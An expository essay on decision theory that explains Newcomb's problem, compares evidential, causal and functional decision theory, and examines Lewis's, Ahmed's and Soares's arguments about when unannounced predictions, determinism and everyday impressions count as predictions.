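# What counts as a prediction in decision theory: announced predictions, implicit predictions and ordinary expectations

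## Newcomb's problem and three ways of evaluating a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. In the simplest cases, what she is unsure about does not depend on her, as when she decides whether to take an umbrella without knowing if it will rain. Cases are harder when somebody has already formed an expectation of what she will choose and acted on it. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, mostly through Newcomb's problem. In that problem the agent knows that a predictor has acted on a prediction of her choice, though in ordinary life she would usually not be told.

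*Newcomblike problems are the norm*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an everyday example. Its writer, then at Google, sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, and pitched it to each of them a little differently, according to which parts seemed likely to appeal to that person. Each pitch depended on a guess about how that team lead makes decisions, and a lead with other habits would have heard a different pitch. The question is whether this guess should make any difference to a team lead's decision, given that nobody has told her about it. The essay classes her situation with Newcomb's problem, along with most decisions that involve other people, so this section explains that problem first.

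### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print, in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick asked the reader to imagine a being whose predictions she trusts with enormous confidence. It has often correctly predicted her choices and other people's, and as far as she knows it has never been wrong about hers. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives the predictor a record of 99 percent accuracy, which makes the arithmetic easy.

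The agent stands before two boxes. The clear one holds 1,000 dollars. The opaque one holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, left it empty if she expected the agent to two-box, and has since gone away. The agent knows all of this except what is in the opaque box. There are four possible payoffs, in dollars:

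| | Predictor expected one-boxing (box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (box empty) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In each column the lower figure is larger by 1,000, which is the basis of the dominance argument for two-boxing. The principle of dominance is to choose an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some, provided the act cannot affect which state obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks the fact that studying changes his chance of passing. In Newcomb's problem the box is already full or empty, and nothing the agent does now will change that, so the proviso seems to hold.

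The argument for one-boxing is that people who one-box nearly always leave with a million, and people who two-box nearly always leave with a thousand.

That second argument works only if "right 99 percent of the time" means right for 99 percent of those who take one box and 99 percent of those who take both. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes this one of his conditions for the problem and distinguishes it from an overall success rate. If 99 visitors in 100 take both boxes, a machine that prints "both" for everybody is right 99 percent of the time overall, but it is wrong about every one-boxer, and no visitor could expect to find a million by taking one box. Neal also requires that the agent have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the box. Thinking done earlier might influence the prediction, and then the dominance argument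 would fail for the same reason as the student's.

More generally, a Newcomb problem is any decision in which a payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, the choice cannot affect that prediction, and one option is better whatever the prediction was.

### What each theory holds fixed

Under all three decision theories considered here, an agent should maximize expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome, measured here in dollars, by its probability if she performs the act, and adds up the products. She then picks the act with the highest total. The theories differ on what she should hold fixed when she imagines acting differently, and therefore on how she should calculate those probabilities.

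Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that has the best expected outcome given that it is performed. An EDT agent treats each possible act as though it were a piece of news. She adds it to what she already believes and lets everything correlated with it shift, past events included. News that she one-boxes makes it 99 percent likely that the box is full, and news that she two-boxes makes it 1 percent likely:

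- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 dollars.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 999,000 for the first total in their discussion of EDT. Their own probabilities give 990,000, which is also what they print later for the same sum.)

This result also holds for predictors far less accurate than 99 percent. With accuracy *r* in both directions, one-boxing is worth *r* × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − *r*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever *r* exceeds 0.5005. Neal relies on this when he argues that a predictor using ordinary statistical patterns could set up a real Newcomb problem. For the same reason, the modest accuracy with which colleagues and acquaintances predict our choices is not by itself a reason to dismiss the comparison with everyday life, provided that the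 prize that depends on the prediction is large compared with the sure gain.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose effects are best in expectation. A CDT agent who imagines a different act lets the consequences of that act change and holds everything else fixed, and the contents of the opaque box belong to everything else. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, state the idea in terms of counterfactuals: for each act, the agent asks what would happen if she performed it. Call her probability that the box is full *p*. Since her act does not move *p*, the same number goes into both sums:

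- One-boxing: *p* × 1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Two-boxing is better by exactly 1,000 dollars whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) states the contrast in statistical terms. EDT evaluates an act by the average utility among agents who in fact perform it, written E(*U* | *A* = *a*). CDT evaluates it by the average utility that would result if an outside intervention set everyone's act to *a*, written E(*U*(*a*)). In both cases the agent uses her own estimate of the average. The two averages differ whenever an act is a sign of something that it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between a sign and a cause with a coin of unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the next but does not cause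 it. The philosopher David Lewis complained that a theory without causation commends "managing the news", which means choosing an act because it would be a good sign about matters outside one's control.

A CDT agent who understands her own theory can foresee that she will two-box, and that the predictor foresaw it too, so her *p* will be about 0.01. She then values two-boxing at 11,000 dollars, as the EDT agent does. They disagree about one-boxing, which the EDT agent values at 990,000 dollars. The CDT agent values it at 10,000, because she thinks that if she took only one box, it would most likely be empty.

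Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a replacement for both. An FDT agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that would be best, counting every place where that output matters. Here, those places include her own choice of boxes and the predictor's model of her. A good predictor has in effect worked through her decision procedure in advance, so when she imagines the procedure ending in "one box", she imagines the predictor's version ending there as well. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that two systems behave as they do because of the same function, whether or not one causes the other. She holds fixed whatever does not depend on the procedure's output. The probability of a full box is therefore 0.99 if the procedure outputs one-boxing and 0.01 if it outputs two-boxing, so the comparison is again $990,000 against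 $11,000, and she takes one box.

EDT and FDT get the same totals here for different reasons. The EDT agent uses the correlation between her act and the prediction, whatever its source. The FDT agent uses it only because the predictor's model depends on the same procedure as her act, and she would ignore a correlation with some other source. Applying FDT therefore requires knowing which things depend on the procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for finding this out, and they call it perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The lack of a method matters little in Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the predictor models the agent. It matters more for the team lead, because it is unclear how much of her reasoning her colleague has modelled.

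### The argument about who is rich

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis addressed the taunt that two-boxers can't be so smart if the one-boxers have the money. He replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The box was already empty when they chose, so taking it alone would have left them with nothing. He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that a good predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich.

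Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept this. They agree that one can invent a predictor to reward any silly rule, such as always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, and that this would be no reason to adopt the rule. But Newcomb's predictor pays the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, however they arrive at that choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists answer that two-boxing is rational *given the agent's current circumstances*, even if she should have prepared for them better.

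Preparing could mean precommitting, which means binding oneself before the prediction to take only one box. CDT supports this as well, because binding oneself in time helps cause the box to be full. But the LessWrong article *Pre-commitment* reports that two-boxers typically think it is too late after the prediction.

Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39 percent favored two-boxing and 31 percent favored one-boxing. Two-boxers also disagree about why taking both boxes is right. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the causal dominance principle behind the standard argument is false, and defend two-boxing on other grounds. Neal thinks the remedy is to describe concrete cases in which a predictor of ordinary abilities could operate, and that taking both boxes is plainly right in those cases. Someone already persuaded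 by the 990,000 figure will probably find that his cases raise the same question.

### Announced, disclosed and implicit predictions

Lewis thought that the argument from riches ends in a standoff, and his reason depends on the agent having heard about the predictor. Suppose the predictor convincingly announces that she will now leave a million only for people who are about to do what is irrational *by the one-boxers' own standard*. This story is contradictory, because once the agent believes the announcement, the act that earns the million has the best expected outcome given that it is performed, and so is rational by that standard. Lewis concluded that irrationality in the EDT sense cannot be richly rewarded "unless by surprise".

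Outside the puzzle, surprise is common. It helps to separate what somebody has told the agent about the existence of a prediction from what she has learned about its content. In the standard Newcomb problem the prediction is *announced*: the agent has heard that it exists. She has not heard what it is. If both boxes were made of glass she would see whether the million was there, and could read off what the predictor expected before making her choice, which makes the prediction *disclosed*. The guess behind the team lead's pitch is neither. It is an *implicit* prediction, one that affects the agent's outcome although nobody has told her that it exists. (She may still work it out for herself. A lead who has sat through enough pitches can probably tell when someone has tailored one to her.)

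If the boxes, predictor and payoffs stay the same but the agent thinks someone filled the opaque box by tossing a coin, her probability of a full box is one half whichever act she imagines. An EDT agent then expects 500,000 dollars from one-boxing and 501,000 from two-boxing, so she takes both boxes. An FDT agent whose picture of the situation contains no predictor does the same. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The announcement does not change a CDT agent's choice, because two-boxing comes out 1,000 dollars ahead for any *p*, but without the announcement she would have had no reason to precommit. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the three theories only for agents whose picture of the situation is accurate, so their result for FDT does not extend to an agent who has no idea that anyone is predicting her.

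In the broad sense needed for everyday cases, a prediction is any state or process that is fixed independently of the act's effects and whose outcome could warrant a belief about what the agent will do. Nobody has to hold that belief, a point that goes back to Lewis's conditions for a Newcomb problem. Whether the team lead should take her colleague's guess into account then depends on five questions, which come in this order because a "no" to either of the first two makes the rest irrelevant.

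1. Is there a prediction? Her colleague guessed how she decides before she decided, and that counts.
2. Does a payoff depend on it? If the guess changed only the order of the slides, she can forget about it. *Newcomblike problems are the norm* grants that people often know how someone makes decisions without this affecting her payoffs enough to matter.
3. How is the prediction connected with her act? The colleague may have thought through her reasons for signing, or may only have noticed which department she runs.
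4. What exactly did the colleague predict? That she will sign is one prediction. That she would sign if the pitch opened with the savings is another, and it can be correct even if she never hears that pitch.
5. What does she know about the prediction? She may have no inkling of it, may suspect it, or may have seen her colleague's notes.

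## How to recognise a prediction that nobody has announced

Unlike an agent in Newcomb's problem, the team lead has to work out for herself whether her situation contains a prediction, so she needs to know which features a prediction must have. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) examines this question while arguing that the two puzzles in its title are the same.

### From the predictor to the fellow prisoner

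In the Prisoners' Dilemma, two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to confess to a crime. In the version Badici uses in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (2023), both get nine years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Whatever the other does, each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if neither does.

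Lewis swapped the prison sentences for money. Each prisoner may take a transparent box with a thousand dollars in it. If she leaves the box, she gets nothing for doing so, but her partner receives a million. Her own payoffs, in dollars, are then:

| | Partner leaves his thousand | Partner takes his thousand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She leaves hers | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| She takes hers | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

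These are the same four figures as in Newcomb's problem, in the same places. Lewis describes the prisoner's position in three clauses: she can take a thousand or leave it; she may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets it; and she gets the million if and only if her partner leaves his thousand. The first two clauses also hold for an agent in Newcomb's problem, but her million depends on somebody having predicted that she would leave the thousand. Lewis argues by broadening "predicted" until it covers the partner's choice.

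He first argues that a prediction need not come before the event. In ordinary English, a new theory can "predict" what people have already observed. In Newcomb's problem, filling the box beforehand is a convenient way to make sure that the agent's choice can't influence what is in it. If something else ensured this, the predictor could make the prediction and fill the box while the agent is choosing, or after she has chosen.

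Nobody has to believe the prediction either. Lewis imagines a computer that sends a pulse of current to a machine, which then puts the million in the box. He also imagines people who fill the box according to the result of some procedure, without thinking of that result as being about the agent. Her decision is the same in all these cases, because her million still depends on a result that somebody could have used to predict her choice. Lewis concludes that no prediction has to take place. It is enough that a "potentially predictive process" goes on and that her million depends on its result. The broad sense of "prediction" introduced earlier comes from this conclusion.

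Lewis thinks the best process of this kind is simulation, in which someone builds a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of her situation, and watches whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, or a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus that corresponds to her in the right way. Even a poor replica may have some predictive power. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, and each prisoner already has one in her partner. So when her million depends on his choice, it depends on a potentially predictive process, and she is in a Newcomb problem. Her partner is in another, with her as the replica, which is why Lewis calls the Prisoners' Dilemma two Newcomb problems side by side.

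Lewis admits that the partner will usually be a rather poor replica. Whether that matters depends on how accurate the process has to be.

### The accuracy threshold

CDT recommends taking the thousand however accurate the process is, so EDT and CDT disagree exactly when EDT recommends leaving it. Call the value of the small prize *S* and the value of the large prize *L*, and let *r* be the ratio *S*/*L*. (This is Lewis's *r*. In the previous section the letter stood for accuracy.) Let *a* be the agent's probability that the process predicts her correctly, given that she takes the small prize, and let *b* be the same probability given that she leaves it. For an EDT agent the two acts are worth:

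- Leaving it: *b* × *L*.
- Taking it: *S* + (1 − *a*) × *L*.

Leaving is worth more when *bL* > *S* + (1 − *a*)*L*. Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives *a* + *b* > 1 + *r*, where *r* = *S*/*L*, and halving both sides gives (*a* + *b*)/2 > (1 + *r*)/2. Lewis calls the left-hand side the average estimated reliability of the process. For a thousand and a million, the right-hand side is 0.5005. If a second thousand is worth less to her than the first, *r* is somewhat higher, because the million is then worth less than a thousand times as much as the first thousand.

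The threshold climbs quickly as the prizes get closer in size:

| Small prize | Large prize | Ratio *r* | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| $1 | $3 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| $1,000 | $1,100 | 0.909 | 0.9545 |

With prizes of 1 and 3 dollars and an accuracy of 0.6 for both acts, leaving the dollar is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.80 dollars, and taking it is worth 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.20 dollars. EDT and CDT then agree that she should take it. At an accuracy of 0.8, leaving is worth 2.40 dollars and taking is worth 1.60, so the theories disagree. In Badici's example, in the last row of the table, a predictor who is right nine times in ten isn't accurate enough to make the theories recommend different acts. If the two prizes were equal, no predictor would be accurate enough to do so.

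EDT's recommendation can be odd because it depends only on the average of *a* and *b*. A predictor who is right about every two-boxer but only about 1% of one-boxers has an average of 0.505, just above the threshold for the standard prizes. One-boxing is then worth 10,000 dollars in expectation and two-boxing 1,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing even though the box will almost certainly be empty. The machine that prints "both" for everybody has an average of 0.5, just below the threshold, so EDT recommends two-boxing.

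### A test for unannounced predictions

Lewis's argument yields a test with four conditions.

1. A payoff depends on how some process turns out. That is, for at least one of her acts, the agent would get something different if the process turned out differently.
2. The outcome of the process could warrant a belief about what she will do, whether or not anybody forms that belief.
3. Her act cannot affect the outcome.
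4. Her estimate of the accuracy, averaged over the two acts, exceeds (1 + *r*)/2.

An agent whose situation meets the first three conditions faces a prediction. The accuracy condition determines whether EDT and CDT recommend different acts, provided that the payoffs follow Newcomb's pattern, with a small sure gain for one act and a larger prize that depends on a prediction that she will do the other. If the accuracy is below the threshold, taking the small prize is rational on any view, as Lewis says in a footnote, though he is still willing to call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem.

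Suppose an experimenter puts two sisters in separate rooms and offers each of them a dollar. If one leaves her dollar on the table, the other gets three dollars. The experimenter tells the older sister that in earlier pairs, 80 percent of participants who took the dollar had a sister who took hers, and 80 percent of those who left it had a sister who left hers. This case passes the test even though nobody in it has predicted anything, because the older sister's three dollars depend on the younger one's choice, that choice is evidence about her own, she has no influence over it, and 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.667. An EDT agent in her position leaves the dollar, because the expected payoff is $2.40 for leaving it and $1.60 for taking it. A CDT agent takes it, because she ends up a dollar richer whatever her sister does.

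Suppose instead that the door between the rooms is open and the older sister chooses first, while the younger one watches and copies her 80 percent of the time. All the probabilities are the same as before, but the case fails the test because the older sister's act now influences whether she gets the three dollars. The younger sister's choice is a reaction to hers and no longer serves as a prediction of it. Dominance does not apply, and CDT and EDT both recommend leaving the dollar, which again has an expected value of $2.40, against $1.60 for taking it. The older sister can't tell the two cases apart from the statistics alone and has to know whether the door is open.

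Two of Lewis's points limit what the test can do. The test uses the agent's own estimate of the process's accuracy, so an agent who doesn't know of the process has nothing to put into the formula. The estimate also has to be about her in particular. The figure of 80 percent describes sisters in general, and the older sister may know something about herself that makes it irrelevant. The same difficulty arises in the smoking lesion, a standard example in which a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer.

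### The dispute over Lewis's claim

Howard Sobel, whose argument Badici reports, pointed out that two prisoners can be nearly certain to choose alike without being in a Newcomb problem. Suppose a prisoner is 99 percent sure that she will take her thousand and, for unrelated reasons, 99 percent sure that her partner will take his. She is then about 98 percent sure that their choices will match. But if she imagines leaving her thousand, she is still 99 percent sure that he will take his. Her *a* is 0.99 and her *b* is 0.01, so their average is 0.5, which is below the threshold. Badici accepts the example but denies that it counts against Lewis's view. In Badici's view, a partner is a good replica because he reasons as she does, and two people can make the same choice without reasoning alike.

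José Luis Bermúdez made a stronger objection, which Badici also sets out. Bermúdez argued that for the dilemma to be a Newcomb problem, the prisoners must be highly confident that they are similar enough to simulate each other. But then they cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which one of them takes the thousand and the other leaves it. A prisoner who thinks two of the four outcomes are practically impossible does not believe she is in a Prisoners' Dilemma, so the case cannot be a dilemma if the prisoners have that confidence.

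Badici replies that Lewis never required high confidence. With the standard prizes, an average accuracy of 0.51 is enough, and all four outcomes are then real possibilities. He also thinks that Bermúdez misreads Lewis's clause, which requires only that the million depend on some potentially predictive process. The rules of the game already make the million depend on the partner's choice, and that choice is such a process, even if a bad one. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also concluded that Bermúdez's argument is unsound and that Lewis was right. Mark Thomas Walker objected that Bermúdez had assumed that the dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem.

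Bermúdez answered Walker with a different argument. He said that the prisoner's dilemma is a problem of strategic choice, in which each player's best move depends on what the others choose for their own reasons. Newcomb's problem is parametric, because only the agent chooses and everything else is part of her surroundings. According to Bermúdez, the predictor practically knows what the agent will do, does not really choose, and has no preferences about the outcome. Walker replied that this distinction doesn't support Bermúdez's conclusion. Badici disputes all three claims about the predictor. He argues that even a very reliable predictor might be wrong this time, and so needn't know what the agent will do. The predictor could also have done otherwise, since the agent's act doesn't cause what the predictor does, and presumably prefers being right to being wrong.

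That last reply is the weakest, because Lewis allows a pulse of current, which has no preferences. But the dispute makes little difference to an agent who wants to know whether her own decision contains a prediction. Her payoffs and evidence are the same whether the process on the other side is a player with aims or a machine. Badici grants that one can reject the identification by definition, for example by requiring that dominance and expected utility recommend different choices in a Newcomb problem.

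A more practical objection is about how often such cases occur. Lewis ended his paper by calling Prisoners' Dilemmas "deplorably common in real life", in answer to people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too strange to learn from. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, replies that the common ones are repeated, as when two countries decide on trade barriers or two manufacturers decide on a price. When the partners will meet again, what one does today can influence what the other does tomorrow, and that part of the payoff fails the test for the same reason as the sisters with the open door. Woodward's point doesn't affect Lewis's claim about a single round, but it reduces the number of everyday examples.

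### The past and the laws of nature

The test may also count too many things as predictions. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens later. If it is true, the arrangement of particles ten million years ago settled whether the agent will take the thousand. Anyone who knew that arrangement and the laws, and could do the calculation, would be justified in believing what she will choose. She also cannot affect what happened ten million years ago. So by this test, the remote past seems to contain a perfectly accurate prediction of everything anyone will ever do.

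The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into an argument against CDT. In his draft *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is nonetheless free to choose. Billy offers her two bets on a proposition P, and she must take one of them. P is the proposition that the past was such as to make her take Bet 2. Her winnings and losses, in dollars, are:

| | P is true | P is false |
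| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | +10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | +1 | −10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, the past made her take it, so P is true and she wins a dollar. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that she should take Bet 2. But the past is outside her control, and Bet 1 pays 9 dollars more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1, which she is certain to lose.

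If we add 10 dollars to every figure, the two bets closely resemble Newcomb's problem. Bet 2 then pays 11 if the past "predicted" it and nothing otherwise, while Bet 1 pays 20 or 9. The small prize is 9 and the large one is 11, so the threshold accuracy is about 0.91. Under determinism, the past has an accuracy of 1.

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post on Ahmed's later book, Wolfgang Schwarz accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He describes the relevant fact about the past as "in effect, a prediction". It would be good news for the agent if this prediction existed, but she can do nothing about it, so he thinks she should take the sure gain, as in Newcomb's problem, though he says he has no strong intuitions here. He suspects that readers side with Ahmed because of how the bets are worded. "The past was such as to make her take Bet 2" implies that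 she takes Bet 2, which she can make false by taking Bet 1. On this reading, P is within her control, and CDT also recommends Bet 2. Ahmed tightened the wording to mention the state of the world on one day in 10 million BC and the actual laws of nature, but Schwarz thinks the natural reading of the new version has the same fault.

Schwarz also asks how Billy would settle the bet. Presumably Billy looks at which bet Suzie took and infers what the past must have been. Her payoff then depends on her act and not on the past, so of course she should take Bet 2. The case therefore fails the test's first condition. It would pass only if something responded to the ancient state itself, or if the agent cared about that state for its own sake. He prefers the second version, in which the agent wants the world of 10,000 years ago to have been of the kind that leads to her lowering her hand, but also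 likes raising it. Few people will find it obvious that she should lower it.

Ahmed's other case gives CDT more trouble. An agent is confident that a certain deterministic theory is true. She must raise her hand to affirm it or lower her hand to deny it, and she wants to tell the truth. It seems clear that she should raise her hand. Schwarz reconstructs how CDT can recommend lowering it, starting from two possibilities about the past. Either the past and the theory together entail that she lowers her hand, or they entail that she raises it.

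- If they entail that she lowers it, then raising it would mean that the theory is false, so she would be affirming a falsehood. By lowering it she would probably be denying a truth, but there is a small chance that the theory is false anyway.
- If they entail that she raises it, then lowering it would mean that the theory is false, so she would be denying a falsehood, which is what she wants. By raising it she would only probably be affirming a truth.

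Lowering her hand has the better outcome either way. So an agent who holds the past fixed, as CDT requires, ends up denying a theory she firmly believes. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that this advice is wrong. In an earlier post, *Decision-making under determinism*, he said the problem arises because the agent controls neither the past nor the laws, although under determinism the two together entail what she does. When she imagines acting differently, she cannot hold both fixed.

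According to Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, a causal theorist wants the agent to affirm the theory she believes and to take both boxes in every Newcomb problem. Elga proved that she can't always do both if she starts from the same beliefs. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) sets out the short proof. Let D be the theory, and let H be the proposition that the past was of the kind which, given D, leads to her raising her hand. In the Newcomb problem, she gets a million if H is true, and a thousand for keeping her hand down. She compares the probabilities supposing she raises her hand with those supposing she keeps it down.

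1. If she keeps it down, H can be true only if D is false. So on that supposition H is at most as probable as the falsity of D.
2. To affirm D by raising her hand, she must find D more probable on the supposition that she raises it than the falsity of D on the supposition that she keeps it down.
3. If she raises it, D can be true only if H is true. So on that supposition D is at most as probable as H.
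4. To two-box however small the sure gain is, she must find H no more probable if she raises her hand than if she keeps it down.

Put together, these make H more probable than itself on the supposition that she keeps her hand down, which is impossible.

Fusco answers by treating the laws of nature as a predictor. Suppose the agent leans towards raising her hand. Since she trusts the laws to have predicted her correctly, she grows more confident that the past was of the kind that leads to raising. If she leans towards keeping her hand down, she grows less confident of this. The prizes in the two problems incline her towards different acts, so her beliefs differ between the problems by the time she acts. Elga's proof is valid, but it only rules out making both choices with the same final beliefs. An agent who faces both problems at once can't avoid the proof in this way. Fusco points out that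 the agent's payoffs are then added together, and that the combined problem is a Newcomb problem only if the sure gain for keeping her hand down is larger than the prize for being right about D. If the gain is smaller, CDT can recommend raising the hand.

Other defenders of CDT change how the agent should imagine acting differently, but there is no agreed repair. Schwarz reports that Cian Dorr lets the remote past vary with the act, which gives the intuitive answer about the theory but abandons some of the thinking that made CDT attractive. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren use impossible worlds as one solution. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives an account in which neither the laws nor the starting conditions would have been different if the agent had acted differently.

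The case about the theory, though, does not involve a prediction in the test's sense. Its payoff depends on whether the theory is true, and the theory alone implies nothing about the agent's hand. As Fusco notes, the agent can be confident of the theory and have no idea what it predicts, because she doesn't know the starting conditions. Even if the case is a problem for CDT, it is no reason to narrow the definition of a prediction.

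Suzie's case does involve a prediction, because a state of the remote past meets the definition. Her act cannot affect it, and its details could warrant a belief about what she will do. Nobody will ever have those details or be able to calculate from them, but Lewis's clause sets no limit on how hard a process may be to read, and any limit would be arbitrary. The requirement that a payoff depend on the process keeps the remote past out of ordinary decisions. Employers and rivals cannot respond to the positions of particles in 10 million BC, only to the parts of an agent's past that they can observe, such as what she did the last time somebody asked her.

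## When the impressions other people form of an agent count as predictions

Besides relying on an agent's record, employers and rivals read her face, posture and tone of voice, usually without trying. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, the essay about the Google team leads, Nate Soares argued from this that most decisions people face are "Newcomblike" whenever other people are involved, and that decisions without this feature are the special cases.

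A decision is Newcomblike in Soares's sense when knowledge of what the agent will do leaks out through channels she doesn't control, and others act on it. This knowledge can be unreliable, since first impressions are often wrong and con men often seem trustworthy. It only has to be correlated with what she ends up doing, so that she would have leaked something different if she had been going to act differently. Soares thinks people seek out such situations, because they seldom hire someone, choose a roommate or make a business deal before getting to know the other person. A CDT agent treats whatever she has leaked as settled and concludes that she may as well do the selfish or timid thing, and that conclusion is what she leaks.

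### The job interview

Soares's example is a candidate who goes to a job interview. Her demeanour, confident or shy, inclines the interviewer for or against her. During the interview she acts either boldly or timidly. With a confident demeanour she gets the job, worth 100,000 dollars, however she acts. With a shy one she doesn't get it, and if she is also bold the interviewer laughs at her, which costs her the equivalent of 10 dollars:

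| | Confident demeanour | Shy demeanour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts boldly | 100,000 | −10 |
| Acts timidly | 100,000 | 0 |

An agent's demeanour reflects what she is going to do. She looks shy if she knows she will be timid, and confident if she knows she will be bold.

Timidity is dominant, because it is just as good as boldness if she looks confident and 10 dollars better if she looks shy. If *p* is her probability that she looks confident, a CDT agent values timidity at *p* × 100,000 dollars and boldness at *p* × 100,000 − (1 − *p*) × 10 dollars. The difference, (1 − *p*) × 10 dollars, approaches zero as she becomes sure that she looks confident, whereas the two-boxer's advantage is always 1,000 dollars. But a candidate who knows that she reasons this way will expect to be timid, so she will look shy and won't get the job.

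In the essay, demeanour matches conduct perfectly. Suppose instead that it matches with probability *q*, whichever way she acts. For an EDT agent the two acts are then worth:

- Boldness: *q* × 100,000 − (1 − *q*) × 10.
- Timidity: (1 − *q*) × 100,000.

Boldness is worth more once *q* exceeds 100,010/200,010, or about 0.500025. Lewis's threshold, which applies when the small gain is certain, would be 0.50005. The threshold is lower here because the 10 dollars are at stake only if she looks shy. At *q* = 0.6, boldness is worth 59,996 dollars and timidity 40,000. So EDT and CDT disagree even if the interviewer reads people only slightly better than a coin toss.

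An FDT agent also acts boldly, as long as her demeanour comes from her own forecast of her decision rather than from something like innate shyness.

### Effects, resolutions and signs

Suppose a firm's records show that its interviewer was well disposed towards 60 percent of the candidates who acted boldly and 40 percent of those who acted timidly. As with the two sisters, what CDT recommends depends on why boldness and the interviewer's favour go together, which the figures don't show.

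If boldness itself wins the interviewer over, acting boldly raises a candidate's chance of getting the job from 40 to 60 percent. CDT then recommends boldness because it has the same expected value of 59,996 dollars, compared with 40,000 otherwise. Reputation works the same way over a longer period. If the interviewer will describe the candidate to other employers next week, her conduct today affects next week's offers, and a CDT agent counts those offers when she calculates expected value. The opinion those employers form is a prediction of how she will behave for them, not of today's conduct, which produced it.

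Another possibility is that the candidate resolved the night before to be bold, and that her resolution made her look confident. CDT recommends making the resolution for the same reason that it recommends precommitting to one-boxing, and Soares agrees. But once she is in the room, her manner has already had its effect, and timidity is again up to 10 dollars better. If she can foresee that she will then drop the resolution, she never really made it, and she will look shy. She therefore needs something to hold her to it, but a small penalty is enough. If she promises to pay a friend 20 dollars if she is timid, timidity is worth 99,980 dollars when she looks confident and −20 when she looks shy, while boldness is worth 100,000 and −10. Boldness is now better in both cases, so CDT recommends it, and because she knows this, she looks confident.

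Finally, the candidate may have nothing to hold her to a resolution, and the interviewer may have made up his mind when she walked in. Boldness then cannot help her and would only be a sign that she had looked confident. This situation, shown in the table, is a Newcomb problem. Deciding how to build a reputation is not a Newcomb problem, and neither is deciding whether to make a resolution, though deciding whether to keep a resolution can be.

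Several of Soares's examples mix these connections. He knows at least two people who can't hold down jobs and who blame bad luck rather than their demeanour. An employer who fires one of them for missing shifts is responding to the missed shifts, and a CDT agent who understood this would turn up. An employer who rejects an applicant at first sight is responding to something the applicant can no longer change. Similarly, the team lead's decision today will influence how her colleague pitches the next project, which a CDT agent takes into account, but it can't influence the pitch she has just heard.

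Soares concedes that many such cases barely affect the agent's payoffs. Many also don't feel like decisions, he grants, because few people worry about how a colleague would have presented an idea to them if they had been in the habit of acting differently. He also thinks people usually do well in these situations, because they care about being nice for the sake of their reputation, or have a sense of honour or fairness that changes what the outcomes are worth to them. A candidate who would pay more than 10 dollars to avoid being ashamed of her timidity is in the same position as the one who made a promise to her friend. Being bold is better for her whatever her face has revealed, so she has no Newcomb problem.

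Predictions in the broad sense are therefore as common as Soares says, but Newcomb problems are much rarer. Ahmed accepts even fewer. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, another of Schwarz's posts on Ahmed's book, the only ones Ahmed considers realistic are Prisoners' Dilemmas of the kind Lewis described. Schwarz finds Newcomb's original problem less far-fetched than people think, because an agent faces it as soon as she believes that her choice has been predicted, whether or not a good predictor exists. This makes announced predictions easier to find, but most of Soares's cases still aren't Newcomb problems, because the agent in them has no such belief.

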